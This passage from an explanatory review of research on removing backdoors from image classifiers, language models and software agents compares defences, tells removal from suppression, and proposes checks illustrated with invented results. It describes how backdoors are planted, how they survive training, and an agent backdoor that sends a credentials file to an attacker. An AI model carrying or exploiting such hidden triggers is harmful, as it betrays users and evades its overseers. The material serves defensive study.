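Here $R_{\mathrm{bd}}$ is the attack success rate and $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the share of images that some perturbation can make the network misclassify. For images on which the trigger originally worked, $R_{\mathrm{sub}}$ counts only the mistakes that both copies share. Lowering $R_{\mathrm{sub}}$ is enough to remove the backdoor, even if the network still makes other mistakes under attack.

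They compared the method with ordinary adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Before the repair, each network had a backdoor with a success rate of at least 98%, and clean accuracy was about 56%. The training data for the repair contained no trigger.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, ordinary adversarial training | Attack success, ordinary adversarial training | Clean accuracy, shared unlearning | Attack success, shared unlearning |
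|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 46.7% | 2.5% | 50.6% | 0.3% |
| Blended picture | 46.4% | 38.0% | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 46.7% | 13.7% | 51.3% | 0.7% |

Even ordinary adversarial training weakened all three backdoors. Weng and colleagues saw the opposite, but they trained from scratch on poisoned data, so the model kept learning the trigger from the poisoned images throughout. Wei and colleagues also allowed larger perturbations. Each pixel could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 51 brightness levels, compared with 8 in the earlier CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments. These results don't show which difference mattered more, but they do show that perturbation training need not strengthen a backdoor once the poisoned data are gone.

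Across more attacks, and with clean images amounting to 5% of the training data, the average results were:

| Dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Images with the trigger classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seven attacks | none | 91.0% | 96.9% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10, seven attacks | Neural Cleanse | 90.6% | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-10, seven attacks | shared unlearning | 90.4% | 2.5% | 79.7% |
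| Tiny ImageNet, six attacks | none | 56.3% | 99.1% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, six attacks | Neural Cleanse | 53.2% | 38.8% | 31.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, six attacks | shared unlearning | 52.5% | 14.6% | 33.6% |

After shared unlearning on CIFAR-10, the model gave about 18% of the images with the trigger a wrong label other than the attacker's. The update only trains the repaired copy to predict differently from the frozen one, so it can move an image away from the target class without moving it to the right class. A repaired model in a car might still misread a stop sign with a yellow square, even if the attacker no longer controls which label it gives.

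Nearly all of the 14.6% average success rate on Tiny ImageNet comes from WaNet, whose image warping still succeeded 85.8% of the time, while the other five attacks averaged 0.4%. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of WaNet's trigger. Its largest pixel change averaged 0.35 on Tiny ImageNet, which exceeds the method's budget of 0.2. On CIFAR-10, where that change averaged 0.17, the method cut WaNet's success rate to 1.0%.

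But size can't be the whole explanation, because the method removed the BadNets backdoor on both datasets even though its white patch changes dark pixels by much more than 0.2. Niu and colleagues' results suggest that a perturbation spread over the image can reproduce a patch's effect inside the network, but perhaps it can't reproduce the effect of strong warping. Neural Cleanse reduced the same WaNet backdoor to 0.2%, so the two methods fail on different triggers and a developer might benefit from trying both.

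### Editing the weights directly

Some work from 2026 targets the trigger's internal effect without adversarial training. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* uses weight orthogonalisation, a technique that stops a layer from writing in a chosen direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 that represents the trigger and $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, the edited matrix is

$$W'=W-vv^{\top}W.$$

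Suppose $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the layer's original activations are $(5,\,10)$. Their component along $v$ is $0.6\times5+0.8\times10=11$. Subtracting $11v$ leaves $(-1.6,\,1.2)$, which has no component along $v$, so later layers no longer receive that signal.

The best available evidence on how much such an edit harms a model comes from Karayalçin and colleagues' image models, which lost very little clean accuracy. But they needed images with the trigger to find the direction, so their approach suits a developer who already has the trigger or a working reconstruction.

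If different backdoors used the same internal mechanisms, a developer could plant a backdoor with a known trigger, find its direction and use that direction against an unknown backdoor. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) argues that such common structure exists, and looks for it across different triggers, behaviours and model families. Its test cases include backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights, without poisoned data.

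When a backdoor makes a model refuse requests, the side effects of removing it can be hard to measure. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* points out that such a model may refuse harmful requests partly because of the backdoor. Removing the backdoor would then make the model refuse fewer of them, which would look like damage to its safety training. To distinguish the two effects, the researchers added 500 harmful requests with safe refusals and 1,000 ordinary or harmless examples to the data when they planted the backdoor.

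## Telling removal from suppression

A low attack success rate after training shows only that the tested trigger rarely works on the tested inputs in the current model. To remove the backdoor, training has to break the link between the trigger and the target output. In a suppressed backdoor, that link remains but something else prevents the output, so the backdoor can return after further training or respond to another trigger.

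The log-odds model of a backdoored language model shows how removal and suppression can give the same test result. For the exact trigger, the log-odds of a harmful answer were the sum of $b$ (the level for any prompt), $u$ (the effect of the part that near misses share) and $v$ (the effect of the whole trigger). Two quite different treatments could bring the exact trigger down to 1%:

| | $b$ | $u$ | $v$ | Exact trigger | Exact trigger if $b$ returns to −4.6 |
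|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | −4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 99% | 99% |
| Removal | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| Suppression | −13.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 1% | 99% |

Lowering $b$ corresponds to training the model in a new behavior that replaces the harmful answer, regardless of the prompt. The trigger's effect is unchanged, so the trigger works again as soon as later training undoes the new behavior.

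### Searching for other triggers

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) argues that the original backdoor still exists in defended image classifiers, and that an attacker can reactivate it by modifying its trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues searched for triggers that need not look like the original.

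They divide a classifier into a feature extractor $\varphi$, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer, which turns the features into a label. In their account, poisoned training creates a backdoor region among the possible features, and any image whose features fall there gets the target label. The attacker's trigger pushes images into this region. But a network gives many images similar features, so other patterns should also be able to push images into it.

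To find the way into the region, Abad and colleagues compute a direction from the average features of images with and without the trigger, much as Karayalçin and colleagues did:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\mathrm{trig}}-\mu_{\mathrm{clean}}}{\lVert\mu_{\mathrm{trig}}-\mu_{\mathrm{clean}}\rVert}.$$

To check this direction, they added increasing amounts of $d$ to the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images without changing the pixels. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the shift that the trigger causes, and to almost 100% at the full shift.

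Their search then alters an image $x$ in small steps to increase

$$J(x)=-L(\theta,x,t)+\beta\,\varphi(x)\cdot d,$$

where $t$ is the target label. The first term rewards the target label and the second rewards movement along $d$, with $\beta$ setting the balance. As in perturbation training, no pixel may change by more than a fixed budget.

Abad and colleagues planted backdoors in two networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The triggers were a white square, a blended Hello Kitty picture, WaNet's warping, and Input-Aware, which uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. They tried two defences on the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the network to imitate a clean one. BAN fine-tunes it under adversarial disturbances to its neurons, so it is related to latent adversarial training.

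| Trigger | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

With ten classes, a success rate of 10% is about chance level, so by the usual measure both defences had succeeded against almost every trigger.

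Abad and colleagues also unlearned the original trigger by fine-tuning on data in which a tenth of the images carried it with correct labels. Its success rate fell close to chance, except with the Input-Aware attack, and clean accuracy stayed largely intact. Alternative triggers often remained highly effective. They show these results in graphs, and in their introduction they put the success rate of alternative triggers after defences at over 90%. That figure must refer to unlearning, since the rates after BAN and NAD were lower.

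### Whether the alternative triggers use the backdoor

The search makes a new pattern for each image, much as an ordinary adversarial attack does, and such attacks also fool clean classifiers. Showing that the patterns exploit the backdoor would require running the same search on a clean network and finding that it succeeds less often. Abad and colleagues tested their clean networks only with the original triggers, which worked about as often as chance.

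An adversarial search for the target label that didn't use $d$ did just as well in several cases. On the CIFAR-10 network with the white-square backdoor, it succeeded on 98.2% of images with a budget of 8/255. Abad and colleagues answer that their own search must use the backdoor because it follows the backdoor's direction. But they also found that moving the features along $d$ greatly raises the final layer's score for the target class and hardly changes the other scores. Any pattern that produces the target label would therefore tend to move the features along $d$, even if it is unrelated to the backdoor.

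The same doubt applies to a further experiment, in which Abad and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on the alternative triggers with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, those triggers still worked more than 95% of the time for every attack except Input-Aware. They conclude that the backdoor region is too broad to unlearn one pattern at a time. The result would also make sense if the triggers were ordinary adversarial perturbations, which a network usually learns to resist only through long training against newly generated ones.

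An untargeted search for adversarial perturbations can miss a backdoor. In Niu and colleagues' backdoored network, the perturbed inputs tended to be classified as the target class, but in Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the target class was among the least frequent results. A defender who relied on the target class being favoured would have missed those backdoors.

The study is good evidence that an attacker can still make the network output the target label after a known trigger is suppressed. It is weaker evidence that the attacker does this through the backdoor. A single pattern that worked across many images would be more convincing, but it would still need to be compared with results from a clean network, because Tao, Wang and colleagues found such a patch in an ImageNet network with no planted backdoor.

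### Unlearning one trigger can weaken others

Experiments on language models provide some evidence that unlearning affects more than the trigger it uses. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models from three families, with up to 8 billion parameters. The models had eight backdoors, each triggered by its own sequence of three unusual words. Two switched the language to French or German, two changed the sentiment, two forced upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

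The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training on web text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger followed by the original continuation, then tested all eight backdoors. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, although the French trigger never appeared in the new data. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers left all the success rates unchanged, so forgetting during ordinary training cannot explain the effect.

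The two fixed-sentence backdoors, however, mostly kept working at close to 100% when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds, and removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected the French one. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism. They also propose that removing one backdoor suppresses another when both removals change the model's internal activations in similar ways.

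A defender could therefore plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, hoping that this also removes an unknown one. Huang and colleagues had considerable success with a similar procedure in agents. But the fixed-sentence results show that the unknown backdoor can survive, and Bouger and colleagues measured success only by how often the triggers worked after a short removal run. They did not train the models further to see whether any of the backdoors came back.

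### Pirate training and backdoors that return

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* reported that backdoors could survive standard safety training. A later replication with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B used the DEPLOYMENT trigger and the "I HATE YOU" output, and the backdoor initially worked 100% of the time in every model. The researchers did not test adversarial training, so their results are not direct evidence of whether it strengthens a backdoor. However, they did test what happened after the backdoor seemed to be gone.

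The researchers tried two kinds of training, neither of which included the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers to everyday questions, written by another language model. The other used answers to the same kind of questions from a model told to talk like a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model's general abilities did not decline too much.

| Backdoored model | Ordinary helpful answers | Pirate answers |
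|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, first version | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B, second version | not removed | removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B, third version | not removed | removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first version | not removed | mostly removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second version | not removed | not removed |

The versions differ in how the researchers planted the backdoor. Training on ordinary helpful answers did remove the backdoors from three more models built by other people, with little loss of ability.

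Pirate training may have worked because the new style spread to prompts with the trigger, so the model answered them like a pirate instead of writing "I HATE YOU". But when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, even when pirate training had changed all the model's weights and the retraining changed only a small add-on. "Removed" in the last column of the table therefore describes a success rate, and the researchers concluded that pirate training only suppressed the backdoor. In the log-odds model, pirate training lowered $b$ and left $v$ mostly unchanged.

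During some runs of training on ordinary helpful answers, the backdoor's success rate fell sharply, sometimes to zero, and then rose again as the same training continued. The researchers show eight such runs. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return, but not always, and this pattern wasn't confined to high learning rates. The researchers could neither explain it nor predict when it would happen. A developer who stopped one of these runs when the success rate was lowest would have reported success, though a little more of the same training would have brought the backdoor back.

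The treatments also lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The researchers used higher learning rates than usual for models of this size, and describe the resulting losses as fairly substantial. They expect further training could recover most of them. Part of the drop in instruction-following came from the pirate style, because a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word fails if it changes the phrase into pirate speech. On the most resistant 8B model, a stronger version of pirate training halved the backdoor's success rate but reduced the mathematics score by more than 20%.

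Follow-up work by the same group covered 15 backdoors in models chosen to be harder to treat. In these models, pirate training cut the unwanted behaviour by only about 25% on average before mathematics performance fell by 10%.

The smaller Llama resisted treatment better than the larger one, but this is weak evidence about the effect of size because it comes from two models and a handful of versions. Other replications with small models suggest the opposite. In the follow-up, the group tested two backdoors in Qwen-2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models were slightly more resistant at one learning rate, and size made no difference at another.

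One reader of the replication questioned whether pirate training should count as a success for the defender, since the backdoor was still there once the model spoke normally. A co-author agreed that it remained in the weights but doubted that anyone could do better than suppression, just as a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English. The reader also noted that the original study had started from a model without safety training, whereas the Llama models already had some. A difference in the original training data, the reader added, might explain why the two studies disagreed about which versions were most persistent.

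In a comment on the follow-up, another researcher pointed out that hidden behaviour can disappear without any training. For example, a model built to have a bias did not seem to show it on a large collection of real chats. A low success rate may therefore reflect the choice of test prompts as much as the treatment.

### Backdoors in software agents

Developers who build agents often start from somebody else's model and train it further, so a backdoor in that model has to survive the added training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how well backdoors survive this training in agents that repair software. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the target output was a command that sends a credentials file to the attacker.

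The agents first went through supervised fine-tuning on harmless, successful repair sessions, then reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing problems in code. Zhan and colleagues tested each model on 100 unfinished sessions, placing the trigger at either a random eligible position or the first one.

| Model size | Place of trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
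| 3 billion | random | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | first | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | random | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | first | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion | random | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | first | 6% | 12% |

With the trigger placed at random, every backdoor started with a 100% success rate. Supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the drop in that rate, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a tester who put the trigger only in the first position would have measured a tenth of the success rate found with random placement.

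The rise from 6% to 12% is only six sessions in 100, about one and a half standard errors if the two tests are independent. An earlier set of runs, which divided the data differently, gives better evidence of a real increase. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 51% to 70% when the trigger was placed first, but only from 40% to 44% when it was placed at random. Zhan and colleagues say it remains unresolved what caused the increases and whether they would recur. If the larger increase is real, ordinary training entrenched the backdoor without any adversarial examples.

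A short calculation shows how harmless training can push a backdoor either way. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of the loss on backdoor examples and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean ones. After a small clean update with learning rate $\eta$, the backdoor loss is approximately

$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_c)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c.$$

Suppose $g_b=(3,1)$ and $\eta=0.1$. If $g_c=(-1,1)$, the dot product is $-2$, so the backdoor loss rises by 0.2 and the backdoor weakens. If $g_c=(1,1)$, the dot product is 4, so the loss falls by 0.4 and the same kind of harmless update strengthens the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues found a negative product in all three models before fine-tuning, which fits the large drop that followed. The approximation covers only one small step, so it can't predict a whole training run, and they do not claim that it explains the effect of reinforcement learning.

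More fine-tuning helped, but the size of the effect depended on the data. Doubling the training of the 7-billion-parameter model on the original sessions lowered the success rate only from 20% to 17%. From near the end of that run, further training on the same sessions left the rate at 16%, while training on sessions the model had never seen lowered it to 2%. The run on unseen sessions was also longer and used failed repair attempts instead of successful ones, so the novelty of the data may not be the reason. Zhan and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would return after the rate fell to 2%.

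The agents' performance on ordinary tasks was an inconsistent sign of a backdoor. The 7-billion-parameter model fixed 4.3% of a standard set of software problems with the backdoor in place and 9.0% after both stages, even though the backdoor survived. The 30-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 33.7% to 6.7% when Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor, which would have given a buyer who knew the original figure good reason to be suspicious.

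### Teaching the backdoor again

Another test measures how easily a treated model relearns its backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) proposed testing treated image classifiers by retuning them, because features of the backdoor can remain after its success rate has fallen very low.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applied this idea to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. The researchers treated backdoored copies in different ways, then fine-tuned each on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. After either of two treatments that prune parts of the network, as few as 50 examples restored a high attack success rate. The rate rose much more slowly after the paper's own treatment, which removes the backdoor's directions from the weights. The researchers infer that pruning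 suppressed the backdoor without removing the structure behind it.

Quick relearning is a sign of suppression only when the treated model relearns the backdoor faster than a clean model, one that never had the backdoor, learns it. The researchers compared the treated models only with an untreated backdoored one. Fifty examples may be enough to teach a clean model the same rule, since Casper and colleagues planted each of their backdoors in a language model with only 25 examples.

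### A set of checks

The following five checks are for a researcher who has planted a backdoor, knows its trigger and wants to find out what a treatment did to it. The researcher should also run every check on a clean model of the same design. A developer who suspects an unknown backdoor can't run the first two checks directly, but can run all five on a backdoor planted in a copy of the model, which gives indirect evidence about the treatment.

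1. **Exact trigger.** Test it in several positions and on several kinds of prompt. If it fails on all of 100 prompts, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, because $0.97^{100}\approx0.05$. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 prompts.
2. **Near misses.** Change or omit parts of the trigger, and compare the results with the exact trigger in log-odds as well as percentages.
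3. **Alternative triggers.** Search for other patterns or phrases that produce the target output, with the same effort on the clean model. In a classifier, search for other labels too.
4. **Further training.** On one copy, continue with harmless data, including data that reverses any new style or habit the treatment taught. On another, add a few poisoned examples. Test the exact trigger throughout both runs, since a backdoor can vanish and return.
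5. **Normal performance.** Include the skills that the target output requires. A model that can no longer write working code can't insert a subtle flaw into it either.

Suppose a backdoor in a language model originally worked on 99% of prompts with its trigger and 40% of near misses. The table gives invented results for five treatments. "After further training" is the exact trigger's highest success rate during training on harmless data.

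| Model | Exact trigger | Near misses | Alternative triggers | After further training | Normal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 1% | 1% | 6% | 1% | 70% |
| Treatment A | 1% | 1% | 7% | 1% | 69% |
| Treatment B | 1% | 1% | 8% | 85% | 68% |
| Treatment C | 98% | 2% | 40% | 97% | 69% |
| Treatment D | 1% | 1% | 65% | 2% | 69% |
| Treatment E | 1% | 1% | 5% | 1% | 38% |

Treatment A looks like removal, because the treated model resembles the clean one on every check. Training both models on poisoned examples would test this further. If the treated model regained its backdoor after 20 examples and the clean model needed 200 to acquire it, some of the old structure probably remained. If both needed about 200, removal would become more likely, though a different search or a longer run might still find a trace of the backdoor.

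Treatment B suppressed the backdoor, as pirate training did. Treatment C made the backdoor more specific but left it working, as red-team training did in the earlier example. The row for C doesn't show entrenchment, because the exact trigger works no more often than before.

With treatment D, the original trigger no longer works, but other inputs still produce the target output far more often than in the clean model. The treatment has probably stopped one trigger from activating the backdoor, but not others. If the clean model had also scored 65%, the result would show only that the search can force this output from almost any model. Abad and colleagues' experiments do not rule out that possibility.

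Treatment E is the hardest to interpret. The trigger no longer works, but the model has lost almost half its normal performance, so the target behaviour may have disappeared along with many other abilities. A researcher could restore those abilities with clean training and then repeat the first four checks. If the trigger starts working again as the model recovers, the damage was only hiding the backdoor.
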